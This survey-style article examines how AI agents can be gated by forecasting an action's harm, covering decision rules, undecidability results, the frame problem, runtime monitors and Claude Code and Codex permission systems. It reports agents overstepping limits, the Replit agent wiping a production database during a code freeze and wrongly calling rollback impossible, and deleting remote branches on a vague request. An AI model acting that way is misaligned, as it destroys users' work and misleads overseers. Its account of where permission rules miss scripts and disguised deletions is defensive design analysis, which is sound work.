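# Predicting an action's consequences before authorizing an AI agent to take it

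## Authorizing actions by their consequences

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Authorization determines which of those actions the agent may take. It is usually based on a list of permissions that somebody writes before the agent starts. Impact-based authorization instead allows or blocks an action according to how much harm it is likely to do, whether or not it is on a list.

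Such a rule depends on a forecast, which is a statement, made before the action runs, of its likely consequences and their impact. A consequence is any change the action causes in the world, immediately or later. Impact is the size of the harm in those consequences, on whatever scale the rule uses. The gate is the mechanism that uses the forecast to decide whether to allow the action, refuse it or ask a person.

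Neither approach is standard for agents yet. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) compares today's agents with early multi-user computers, which lacked role-based access control, and argues that agents have no standard mechanism for authorizing each action before it runs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes permission frameworks for AI as still at a relatively early stage of development.

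### Least privilege and the open-ended task

Least privilege is the security principle that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. A permission is one form of access. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives the example of separate permissions to read and to write. The principle suits a nightly backup program well, because the program only reads certain folders and writes to one disk, and an administrator can quickly list both permissions. An attacker who takes over the program still cannot use it to send email.

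Permissions are harder to set in advance for an agent with an open-ended task. Somebody who asks an agent to find out why a website is slow cannot say beforehand which logs, databases and configuration files it will need, because finding that out is much of the task. The difficulty of listing in advance every action or permission that such a task may need is called the enumeration problem. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, illustrates it with an agent that receives production credentials and the goal "fix grades and notify everyone". Which grades to change, what to change them to and whom to notify become clear only during execution, when the agent already holds the credentials.

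The problem is older than AI agents. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) describes organizations whose analysts must pool information from several departments in response to outside events. The information they need depends on the event, so nobody can predict it. An organization that tries to specify access in advance anyway tends either to block necessary sharing or to grant near-blanket access. The paper gives the example of a hedge fund manager who occasionally makes a large bet on a single stock and needs detailed information about it. Under the traditional scheme, he gets either access to most of the firm's secrets or sanitized summaries that are no use for the bet.

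Users of coding agents tend to give them blanket permissions over time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and that many set up blanket rules for convenience, such as permission to run any shell command. Anthropic built a mode with fewer prompts that drops the blanket rules it knew to be dangerous, but conceded that any list of such rules would be incomplete.

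Least privilege still works when someone can tell in advance which access an agent should not have. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a destructive migration against a live database during a code freeze and erased records for about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. One of the causes UT Austin lists is a single credential that gave access to both the development and production systems. An operator could have withheld the production credential without foreseeing the migration. Permission lists work badly for actions within an agent's legitimate access, which it may use well or disastrously.

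### From kinds of action to sizes of harm

A coarse form of impact-based authorization sorts actions by the kind of consequence they have. The UT Austin slides use five tiers, each with a default control. Reading a repository and editing a private working copy both run automatically. Opening a draft for colleagues triggers a notification. Sending email or deploying software needs a person's approval of that exact effect, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) similarly had participants with no professional software background each set one standing rule per category of action, such as spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information.

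Categories like these are easier to write than a list of tools and arguments, but they don't distinguish deleting an empty folder from deleting a month of a colleague's work. A more precise rule needs an estimate of how much harm a specific deletion would do, given the current state of the repository.

Even a perfect estimate of an action's harm doesn't show whether the agent was authorized to take it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents stay within what their users have authorized, separates unauthorized actions with direct harmful consequences from those without them. One of its examples is reacting to one's own pull request (a proposed change to shared code) without authorization, which exceeds the assignment but causes no conventional harm. A gate that checks only impact would allow this reaction. To block it, the designer must either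 check authority separately or count overstepping as a harm with its own severity.

### What a forecast must contain

A case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log shows what goes into a forecast. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In git, the version-control system most programmers use, a branch is a named line of work. Local branches are stored on the user's own machine, and remote branches are stored on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

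A useful forecast starts with what the action will change. If a command will delete branches from a shared server, the forecast should include which branches will be deleted, that one holds work that exists nowhere else, and that an automated job will fail because it builds software from another. The description "runs a delete command" leaves out these consequences.

Each change then needs a probability. The branches will almost certainly disappear, but it is much less certain that work will be lost, because the colleague who wrote it may have a copy on her own machine.

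Severity is the harm a change does if it happens, measured in a unit such as hours or money. Much of it depends on whether anyone can undo the change. After the Replit deletion, the agent reported that rollback was impossible, but the restore worked. A forecaster who makes the same mistake beforehand can greatly overstate the harm, and one who assumes a backup that does not exist understates it just as much.

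A forecast also holds only for the state of the system on which it was based. If a colleague adds new work to an "old" branch after the forecast and before the deletion, the forecast no longer describes the branch being deleted. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists several such problems: evidence expires, operational conditions change, a new policy version takes effect, or the action itself changes after the gate has ruled on it. The remedy in the UT Austin slides is to record the facts on which an approval rests, let the approval expire after a short time (15 minutes in their example), and check the facts again just before execution. If any fact has changed, the agent must stop and prepare a new request.

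The last part is the horizon, which is how many steps or how much time after the action the forecast covers. Deleting the branches may look harmless in a one-minute forecast because nobody has complained yet, but a three-week forecast may include a colleague who comes back from leave to find her work missing. A longer horizon covers more of the harm, but the forecaster also has to guess what other people and the agent will do in the meantime.

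### Two decision rules

Suppose the forecast divides the future into separate outcomes, numbered 1 to n. Outcome i has probability pᵢ and severity vᵢ, and the gate has a limit L. One rule allows the action if its expected impact is within the limit:

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ ≤ L

The other rule allows it only if its worst credible impact is within the limit. "Credible" needs a definition, because almost any command could conceivably do something terrible. One way is to choose a small probability ε and take the largest loss v for which the chance of losing v or more is at least ε:

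max { v : P(loss ≥ v) ≥ ε } ≤ L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the branch deletion has a 5% chance of destroying 40 hours of a colleague's work and otherwise does no harm. Its expected impact is 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 0 = 2 hours. With ε at 1%, its worst credible impact is 40 hours. If the limit is 8 hours, the expected-impact rule allows the deletion, but the worst-case rule forbids it. The table adds two more actions under the same limit, also with invented numbers.

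| Proposed action | Chance of harm | Harm if it happens | Expected impact | Worst credible impact | Expected-impact rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete local branches | 5% | 4 hours | 0.2 hours | 4 hours | allow | allow |
| Delete remote branches | 5% | 40 hours | 2 hours | 40 hours | allow | refuse |
| Migrate the production database | 0.5% | 10,000 hours | 50 hours | 0 hours | refuse | allow |

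The worst-case rule can be less cautious than the average, as the migration shows. The disaster is bad enough to dominate the average, but its probability is below the 1% floor, so the worst-case calculation excludes it. To guard against rare catastrophes, a designer has to set the floor very low, and the gate will then refuse many actions.

The rules also differ in which estimates the forecaster must get right. Under the expected-impact rule, the decision on the remote branches changes once the chance of harm passes 20%, since 0.20 × 40 = 8. A forecaster who puts the chance at 5% when it is really 25% therefore causes a missed harm, a harmful action that the gate allows. The worst-case rule gives the same decision at either figure, because both are above the floor, so the forecaster needs a sound estimate of severity but only a rough idea of probability. The drawback is false alarms, harmless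 actions that the gate refuses. If the invented numbers are right, 19 out of 20 refusals of this kind stop a deletion that would have hurt nobody. Where to put the limit depends on how bad each kind of error is.

A limit on single actions also doesn't limit their total risk. Twenty independent deletions like this one would each pass the expected-impact rule, with an expected loss of 2 hours, but together they have an expected loss of 40 hours and a 64% chance that at least one destroys somebody's work. An agent that takes many actions therefore needs to track the risk it has already taken.

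### The precedent in access control

Risk-adaptive access control is an earlier attempt at this in computer security, for people reading documents. One definition, reproduced in NIST's *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control*, is access control under a policy that takes into account operational need, risk and heuristics. In 2004 JASON, a scientific panel that advises the US Department of Defense, proposed such a system for classified information. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel wanted the government first to decide how many secret documents it could tolerate losing each year, and then to widen access until risk reached that level. The panel meant to judge risk by the transaction. It considered showing a cleared person a document once on a secure screen less risky than handing over a paper copy, The Washington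 Times (2004) reported. Its example of a unit was a token for one day's on-screen access to one document by an average person with Secret clearance, but Cheng and colleagues note that the panel gave no mathematical model for quantifying the risk. Their own model, Fuzzy MLS, multiplies the value of the information by the probability of unauthorized disclosure. They derive the value from the document's existing sensitivity level, assuming that each level stands for roughly an order of magnitude more damage. The probability is P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂, where P₁ is the chance that the reader gives in to temptation and P₂ is the part of the chance of an accidental slip that the organization will not accept, given how much the reader needs the information. P₁ rises along an S-shaped curve with a temptation index, a^(o−s)/(m−o), where o is the document's sensitivity, s is the reader's clearance, a is a constant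 greater than 1, and m is a sensitivity at which they would no longer let a machine decide. The system allows low-risk requests and denies high-risk ones. For requests in between, it can allow access with extra auditing or count the excess risk against the reader's personal risk budget.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that their probabilities are guesses, but argued that every access decision is a guess about the future and that people can at least rank two requests consistently by how likely misuse is. A ranking alone is not enough for an agent's gate, which needs a number to compare with an 8-hour limit. Prediction was also easier for Fuzzy MLS because it covered only one kind of event, disclosure, and used labels that people had already attached to documents and readers. A git branch has no label recording how much harm losing it would do. The same paper discusses an earlier risk model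 for autonomous software agents, which seemed to require knowing in advance the outcome of every combination of state and action. Cheng and colleagues doubted that anyone could obtain such knowledge in general.

"Forecaster" therefore refers here to whoever or whatever produces the forecast for each action as it comes up, or stands in for it. There are five main candidates. A static rule is a judgement about a kind of action, written before the agent runs and applied without a model. It might refuse every remote deletion, regardless of what the branches contain. The acting agent, which proposes the deletion and would carry it out, can give its own estimate. An action classifier is a separate model that reads the proposed command and decides whether to allow it. Anthropic chose this method for Claude Code's auto mode. A world model predicts the state of the environment after the action, in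 this case the repository without those branches. A trial run executes the deletion on a copy, so that the gate can check the effects before anything happens on the shared server.

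## Why the forecast can be as hard as the task

Some consequences are easy to predict, such as those of renaming a file that nobody else uses. But an agent with an open-ended task may propose almost any action, and computer scientists have proved that no forecaster can be right about all of them. One of the proofs concerns permissions themselves.

### Where a permission can spread

Before giving a colleague access to a file, a user may want to know whether the colleague could pass that access to someone who should not have it. Answering that question means forecasting one kind of consequence, the spread of an access right. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm could always answer it.

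An access matrix is a table of a computer's permissions, with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object (a file or another subject). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as read, write or own. The matrix changes only through a fixed set of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells, then performs one or more primitive operations, which enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, one command might let a file's owner enter "read" in a friend's cell. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that did not contain it. Since an owner can always share a file, the analyst first removes the owner and other trusted people from the matrix, then asks whether anyone else could spread the right.

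Harrison and his co-authors proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every such system. Their proof uses the matrix to imitate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, and switches between a finite number of internal states. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's state. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that makes the corresponding change in the matrix. When the machine moves past the end of the used tape, the command creates a new subject.

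The right that represents the machine's final state then leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every machine, whether it will ever finish. An algorithm that could always predict leaks would solve this problem, so no such algorithm exists.

The question becomes decidable, meaning that some algorithm always answers it correctly, if every command performs only one primitive operation. Such a command cannot both create an object and give somebody rights over it, which limits how much new objects can contribute to a leak. The original proof bounds the length of the shortest sequence of commands that causes a leak, so an algorithm can search all sequences up to that length. Tripunitara and Li found in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that this proof wrongly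 ignores deletions, but they corrected it and the result stands. The result has little practical use because real systems rarely meet the condition. In the 1976 paper's model of Unix, even creating a file takes two operations, one to create it and one to record its owner.

Real computers have finite storage, which also makes the question decidable in principle, but it can still be very hard. Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete when no command creates subjects or objects. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case.

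### What a program will do

Agents also write and run programs, and no general method can predict everything a program will do. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. A forecaster can easily check whether a script contains the word "delete", but no algorithm can determine for every script whether running it will ever delete a shared folder.

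The same kind of argument works for deletion. A script can run any calculation and then delete a folder. It will delete the folder only if the calculation finishes, so a forecaster that was right about every such script would solve the halting problem. These scripts need not be malicious. An agent might well write one that adjusts a statistical model until the results stop changing and then deletes the folder of temporary files.

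An operator can avoid the halting problem by stopping every program after an hour, but forecasting what a program will do within that hour may still take about as long as running it. This follows from the reasoning behind the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. In the theorem's usual modern form, if g(n) is easy to compute and grows faster than f(n) log f(n), then some problem can be solved within g(n) steps but not within f(n) steps, where n is the length of the input.

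Suppose a forecaster could always tell within half an hour whether a program would delete a particular folder in its first hour on the same computer. A programmer could then write a program that contains the forecaster and applies it to a copy of the program's own text. The program stops without deleting anything if the forecast is "will delete", and deletes the folder if the forecast is "will not delete". Either way, it finishes in little more than half an hour and the forecast is wrong, so no forecaster can be both that fast and always right.

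The argument shows only that any given fast forecaster will get some programs wrong. Most scripts that an agent writes may still be easy to predict. The difficulty also has an upper limit, because a forecaster that knows a program's inputs can simulate an hour of its run in roughly an hour.

When a program's input is unknown, forecasting its behavior can take far more computation than running it, because the forecast has to account for every possible input and the run uses only one. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of checking that a program always finishes within 100 steps. The program can read at most 100 input symbols in that many steps, so a checker can simulate it on every input of that length. With only two possible symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such inputs, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, though a clever checker can often skip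 most of them.

### Side effects and the frame problem

These theorems apply to formal systems, in which every rule is known. Artificial intelligence researchers found a different difficulty when they tried to make robots reason about the effects of their actions in the physical world. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates it in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots.

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will also bring the bomb. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before taking it. R1D1 has just proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the color of the walls, and is working on the number of times the wheels will turn,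 when the bomb explodes. The third robot, R2D1, sorts implications by relevance so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still adding to its list of things to ignore when the bomb goes off.

R1D1's trouble comes from the way early planning programs represented actions. The programmer described a situation as a set of logical statements, and the program deduced which statements would be true after an action. But "the robot moves the block onto the table" does not logically imply that a blue block will still be blue, so the programmer had to add a rule, or frame axiom, saying that moving a block leaves its color unchanged. Picking up a block and giving it to someone each required another rule. With 50 kinds of action and 200 features that might change, a complete set would have around 10,000 rules. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem. Shakey, an early robot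 at the research institute SRI, could consider all its frame axioms only because it worked in a very simple environment.

One shortcut is to assume that an action changes only what its definition lists. This removes most of the rules, but it repeats R1's mistake, because the definition of "pull the wagon" does not include the bomb. Accounting for such indirect effects is the ramification problem. In Dennett's example, a program that defines carrying a plate to the table only as moving the plate will predict that the turkey on the plate stays in the kitchen. A programmer can add a rule for plates, but other exceptions will need their own rules.

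Better probabilities would not solve this by themselves. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that has the correct probability for every detectable effect of its action. It is 78.64% sure the wheels will make a noise and 99.7% sure the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to find the fact about the bomb among thousands of others before time runs out. Philosophers have since broadened the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* quotes Jerry Fodor, who asked how a machine's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate after the machine has begun a course of action.

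One objection is that the problem belongs to a method that researchers have largely abandoned. Conscious Entities' *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) describes a reply by Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars, who pointed out that the original problem arose in systems that drew conclusions only through formal logic. The objection works for R1D1's problem, because a language model does not prove that the walls will keep their color before it considers the bomb. But a language model can still make R1's mistake, and while R1 knew where the bomb was, a forecaster for an AI agent often lacks the equivalent fact.

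### Dropping a database table

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a database server. The agent finds a large table called `customer_regions` that looks unused and proposes deleting it. In SQL, the standard language for databases, this takes one command, `DROP TABLE customer_regions`, which may run in under a second.

To forecast the consequences, somebody has to find out what reads the table. The database usually records which of its own stored queries depend on it, but not which outside programs do. The company's website might use the table to calculate delivery charges, a billing program might use it once a quarter to work out tax, and an analyst might have a spreadsheet that loads it every January.

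The forecaster could search the source code of every service for the table's name, but this will miss a program that assembles the name while running, for instance by joining "customer_" to a word from a settings file. Which names such a program could produce is a question about its behavior, so Rice's theorem applies. The forecaster could also examine the database's logs. A month of logs would probably show queries from the website but not from the quarterly billing program, and even a full year might miss a program that an employee finished yesterday and plans to start tomorrow.

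Even with a complete list of the programs that read the table, the forecaster still needs to know what each one does when the table is missing. The website might stop taking orders, which people would notice in minutes. The billing program might treat every customer as being in a default region and send out thousands of wrong invoices before anyone notices.

The forecast may need wider access than the action does. An agent can drop a table with a single permission on one database, but the forecaster may have to read the code, settings and logs of every department to predict the effects. Giving the forecaster this access creates a new target for attackers.

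### A bound instead of an exact forecast

The best reply is that a gate only has to check whether the harm is below a limit, which doesn't require an exact forecast, and it can treat doubtful cases as harmful. The theorems don't rule out this kind of cautious forecaster, because they apply to forecasters that are always exact.

A cautious forecaster answers "certainly will not delete" only when it has proof, and "might delete" otherwise. For the program that does the opposite of its forecast, the forecaster answers "might delete", and the program then stops without deleting anything. The forecast was a false alarm, but it did not miss any harm.

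Hamlen and colleagues describe the same approach for the requirement that a program eventually finish. No algorithm can always tell whether a program will finish, but a checker can accept only programs that finish within 100 steps. Every program it accepts meets the requirement, but it rejects programs that would finish after more than 100 steps.

For the table, the gate can use a cautious estimate of the harm instead of searching for everything that reads it. Suppose that only five analysts can connect to the database, and that the agent has a tested backup, which an administrator can restore in one hour. If the analysts notice the loss at once and cannot work until the table is back, the deletion takes up at most five hours of their time and one of the administrator's. The total of six hours is below the 8-hour limit used earlier, so the gate can allow the deletion. This estimate depends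 on somebody noticing quickly. If a report silently leaves out the missing data and a manager acts on it, the harm could be much larger.

A bound on an action's harm is useful only if it is reasonably tight. "This action might do unlimited harm" is a safe bound on every action, but a gate that relied on it would refuse everything. The number of false alarms a cautious gate raises in practice therefore matters as much as its safety.

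Programming language design offers an encouraging precedent. A grammar is ambiguous if it allows two readings of the same text, and no algorithm can detect ambiguity in every grammar of the usual kind. But a test called LR(k) accepts only unambiguous grammars. It also rejects some unambiguous ones, but most programming languages have grammars that pass. Harrison and colleagues hoped to find a similar test for permissions that would cover most of the systems people build. They did not succeed, and thought the problem very difficult.

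Checking an answer can also be easier than finding it. An agent might spend two hours working out why a website is slow and then propose changing one setting on a test server. The gate only has to check that the setting affects nothing but the test server, which doesn't require repeating the investigation.

A gate needs proof that an action is safe, which is often harder to check than proof that it is harmful. Showing that a right can leak takes only one sequence of commands that leaks it, while showing that it can't leak requires ruling out every sequence. For systems with one operation per command, Harrison and colleagues concluded that a short proof of a leak always exists when a leak is possible, but that short proofs of safety probably do not always exist.

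One way around this is to make the proposer do the hard work of finding a proof. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys a given policy, and the computer checks the proof mechanically before running the program. At first people had to write these proofs by hand, but for some policies a compiler can now produce them from programs in suitable languages. The method could work for an agent's scripts if somebody can state the policy precisely, such as "writes only to this folder", but nobody can write a comparable proof that dropping a database table will not upset customers.

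### What a monitor can enforce without a forecast

A gate could also avoid long forecasts by checking each step just before it happens. Mechanisms of this kind monitor a program as it runs, using only the steps so far and the next one, and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider studied which policies they can enforce.

His answer is that they can enforce only safety properties, which in this technical sense are rules that some bad thing never happens. Such a policy must meet three conditions:

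- The monitor can judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs the program might have made.
- Once a partial run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file. It allows every step until the program reads one, and then allows everything except sending.

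People usually want the program not to reveal what is in the file, but this rule is not a safety property. Whether a message reveals the contents depends on whether the program would have sent something different had the contents been different, and the monitor cannot check this because it observes only one run. It can enforce the stricter ban on sending, but will then block harmless messages too. The monitor also cannot guarantee that a seller delivers after a customer has paid. It can stop the seller from doing anything else first, but a seller who does nothing breaks no rule that the monitor can enforce.

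Hamlen and colleagues point out that, within these limits, monitors can enforce some undecidable policies that no advance check can, because they can wait until the forbidden event is about to occur. No algorithm can always tell whether a script will ever delete the shared folder, but a monitor can let the script run and block the deletion when it comes. But the script may have done half its work by then, and somebody may have to undo it.

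This works for the folder because the harm happens at a step the monitor can block, but some harm does not. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), distinguish actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three minutes after a failure, because it can block logins. But it cannot enforce a rule that every request must receive a response within three minutes, because it cannot stop time from passing. The second rule is a safety property, so Schneider's condition is necessary but not sufficient for enforceability. Schneider had already noted the problem with deadlines.

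The dropped table raises the same problem. When the billing program starts on the first day of the next quarter and finds no table, a monitor on the agent can at most record the failure. The last step it could have blocked was the `DROP TABLE` command, months earlier, and it would have needed a forecast that reached the next quarter to identify that command as one to block.

### When the forecast costs more than the task

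The forecast is easier than the task when most of the work is finding the right action and that action affects only a small, well-recorded part of the system, as with the change to the test server. A generous limit also helps, because a rough bound is then enough to decide most cases. The forecast may even be exact if the setting is restricted enough, such as a private folder that no other program can read.

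Forecasting takes about as much work as the task when the action is to run a program that nobody knows how to predict except by running it. If the forecaster has the same inputs and starting state, a simulation takes about as long as the program. Forecasting is also about as hard as the task when the task is itself to work out consequences. If a company asks the agent to delete every table that nobody needs, most of the task is finding out who needs each one. A separate forecaster that checks the agent's conclusion independently has to repeat much of that work.

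The forecast takes more work than the task when a short action affects many programs and people through connections that nobody has recorded. It also takes more work when the result depends on inputs the forecaster doesn't have, or when the limit is so strict that the estimate must be precise. All of these problems get worse when the forecast has to cover a longer period.

An operator can sometimes make forecasting easier by changing the system instead of improving the forecaster. If the company requires every service to register the tables it reads, and the database rejects queries from services that have not done so, the forecaster can find every service that may read `customer_regions` by checking one list. It would still have to estimate how much harm each service's failure would do.

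## Static rules as forecasts written in advance

A static rule requires no forecasting while the agent runs, because its author has already made one forecast for a whole class of actions. The rule "file reads need no approval", for example, rests on the forecast that reading a file rarely does enough harm to justify stopping the agent. When the agent proposes a read, the gate only has to check that the action belongs to the class. The check takes almost no time and gives the same answer every time, and an instruction hidden in a web page cannot change the answer.

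A static rule is weak because it gives every action in a class the same decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 1,000 deletions inside a project folder, 998 remove temporary files and two each destroy 40 hours of unsaved work. The average harm is 0.08 hours, far below the 8-hour limit used earlier, so a rule that allows the whole class looks safe. It still lets through both deletions that the gate should stop. The rule's author can write a narrower rule only if something in the proposed action distinguishes those two from the rest.

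### What a rule can check

A coding agent acts by issuing tool calls. Each call names a tool, such as one for reading files or running shell commands, and supplies arguments, such as a file path, a web address or a command. A static rule is a pattern that the gate compares with the tool name and arguments. In Claude Code, `Read(./secrets/**)` covers reads of anything in the `secrets` folder, `WebFetch(domain:github.com)` covers fetches from github.com, and `Bash(npm run *)` covers commands that begin with "npm run".

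The user marks each pattern as deny, ask or allow. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. The first match decides, so when two rules conflict, the more cautious forecast applies. Anthropic explains that a more specific rule gets no priority. A user who denies all `aws` commands, which control Amazon's cloud services, cannot make an exception for `aws s3 ls`, which only lists what is stored there.

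A tool call doesn't describe the state of the system, such as whether a branch holds the only copy of somebody's work. It also doesn't include the contents of a script it runs. A rule can match the script's name in `python cleanup.py`, but the effects depend on the code in the file. A rule that checks one call at a time also can't connect reading a customer list with emailing it to somebody ten steps later.

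Even the text a rule can check is a weak guide to what a command will do, because a program takes much of its input from elsewhere, including variables, settings files and the current folder. The command `npm test` runs whatever the project currently defines as its tests, and an agent working on the project may have just changed them. Many different commands can also have the same effect, so a pattern that matches one will miss others. Anthropic says that patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments are fragile, and does not regard a deny rule for a command as a security boundary around the program.

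Another gap is that rules about file paths govern "tool calls, not the processes they start", as the UT Austin slides put it. Claude Code applies these rules to its own file tools and to common commands it recognizes, but not to a script that opens files itself.

### The forecasts built into Claude Code

Claude Code has built-in forecasts that apply before a user has written any rules. In Manual mode, these include the prompts before commands and file changes, while file reads need no approval, as Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains. In recent versions, interactive sessions start in auto mode instead, where a classifier reviews whatever the static rules do not settle. The table shows what happens to five actions in each mode when the user has written no rules.

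| Proposed action | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project | runs | runs |
| Edit an ordinary file in the project | asks | runs |
| Run the project's tests | asks | classifier decides |
| Change a file in the project's `.git` folder | asks | classifier decides |
| Delete the user's home directory with `rm -rf ~` | asks | asks in a terminal, and refuses if nobody answers |

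The forecast that reading is harmless has exceptions, which Anthropic handles individually. In auto mode, Claude Code asks the first time one of its file tools reads outside the project. It also asks before reading from a network path, because even looking up such a path can contact another computer and, on Windows, send it the user's credentials. Some shell commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, count as read-only and run without a prompt. Changing folders is also harmless on its own, as are many `git` commands. Claude Code asks before a command that combines the two, because running `git` in a different folder can start hooks, which are small programs somebody has attached to that folder.

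Letting an agent edit project files without asking assumes that mistakes there are easy to find and reverse. Anthropic recommends Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode to users who would rather review changes afterward than approve each one. In this mode, Claude Code also runs common file commands inside the project without asking, including `rm`, which deletes files.

Some files inside a project are exceptions because changes to them can do damage later. Anthropic's list of protected paths includes the `.git` folder, Claude Code's own settings and the shell's start-up files. A line added to a start-up file does nothing at first, but it will run whenever the user opens a new shell. Claude Code sends every write to these files for approval or review, even if the user has an allow rule for them. This is a crude substitute for predicting what each write will eventually do.

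Anthropic lets no allow rule approve `rm` or `rmdir` commands aimed at critical paths, because the possible harm is so large. These paths include the root of the file system, the folders directly below it, the home directory, and the working directory and its parents. Like the worst-case rule described earlier, this restriction uses a severity that its author fixed in advance and no estimate of probability.

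A path still gives little information about the harm a command could do. In `acceptEdits` mode, `rm -rf build` in a project on the user's main disk normally runs without a prompt, even if someone has saved handwritten notes in `build`. The same command on a USB drive triggers a warning about a dangerous deletion, even if the folder contains only files that a program can regenerate. A rule that checks only the folder's location can't avoid such missed harms and false alarms.

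### When Claude Code cannot tell

A rule also needs an outcome for commands that its author did not foresee. To decide whether a command is read-only, Claude Code first parses it, splitting it into parts as the shell would. If it cannot parse part of the command, it treats the command as one that might change something and, in Manual mode, prompts the user. It also prompts the user for any command longer than 10,000 characters, which is too long for the parser.

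Variables cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent proposes `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, which deletes everything in the folder whose name is stored in the variable `DIR`. If `DIR` is empty, the command becomes `rm -rf /*` and tries to delete everything on the computer. A bug of this kind in the Linux version of Steam, a video game store, erased users' files in 2015. Claude Code cannot rule out an empty variable from the command's text, so it treats the command as a critical-path removal. The agent can fix this by writing out the folder's full name or by using `"${DIR:?}"`, which makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty. With the second version, a simple check can establish that this accident won't happen.

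Claude Code sometimes can't determine whether a command contains a deletion. If the shell might interpret the text differently from Claude Code's parser, the command could contain a removal that the parser did not check. Claude Code then reports "Dangerous rm operation not ruled out", even if `rm` does not appear in the command, and handles the command like a critical-path removal. A general permission to run shell commands does not override this handling.

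Asking for approval works only if somebody is there to answer. In auto mode, the terminal prompt for such a command has a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers in that time, Claude Code refuses the command and sends the agent instructions on what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further commands of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. An unattended agent can therefore keep working on other parts of its task.

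This caution applies only to commands that the check recognizes or treats as doubtful. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some deletions and covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, although other programs can delete the same folders. It also recommends limits enforced by the operating system.

### The sandbox boundary in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies on such limits from the start. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the aim is to let low-risk everyday actions run without friction while riskier ones stop for review. Codex separates the two mostly by checking whether an action needs to leave the sandbox, a restricted environment in which the operating system blocks a program from reaching anything outside it.

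According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, when a user starts Codex in a folder on their own computer, Codex checks whether the folder is under version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. Codex recommends a preset called Auto if it is, and a read-only mode if it isn't. The recommendation amounts to a forecast of whether the user will be able to undo the agent's mistakes.

Under Codex's Auto preset, the agent can read files, edit files in the workspace (the current folder and temporary folders) and run commands in the workspace without asking. Network access is off. If a command needs the network or has to change a file outside the workspace, Codex stops and asks the user. Users can also send these requests to a reviewing model, or turn the prompts off and keep the sandbox, in which case the agent can do only what the sandbox allows.

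The boundary restricts actions by where they take effect rather than by how much harm they are expected to do, so it is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. An agent needs approval to download a public weather report because the download uses the network, though it harms nobody. The agent needs no approval to overwrite a week of uncommitted edits in the workspace. Codex reduces this second risk by making the `.git` folder read-only, which protects versions the user has already committed but not work that exists only in the overwritten files.

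The operating system applies the boundary to every process the agent starts, which is an advantage over rules about text. The gate does not need to inspect the contents of `cleanup.py`, because the script can't change files outside the workspace or send anything over the network, whatever its code does. This bounds the consequences in the way discussed in the previous section, including side effects that nobody thought of.

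How well a sandbox limits harm depends on the operating system's controls and on what is put inside it. If a sandbox contains a password for the company's database and has network access, the agent could do harm outside the workspace. In the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers, secrets such as passwords are available during setup, but OpenAI removes them before the agent begins work. The agent never has these secrets, so there is no need to forecast the harm it could do by leaking them.

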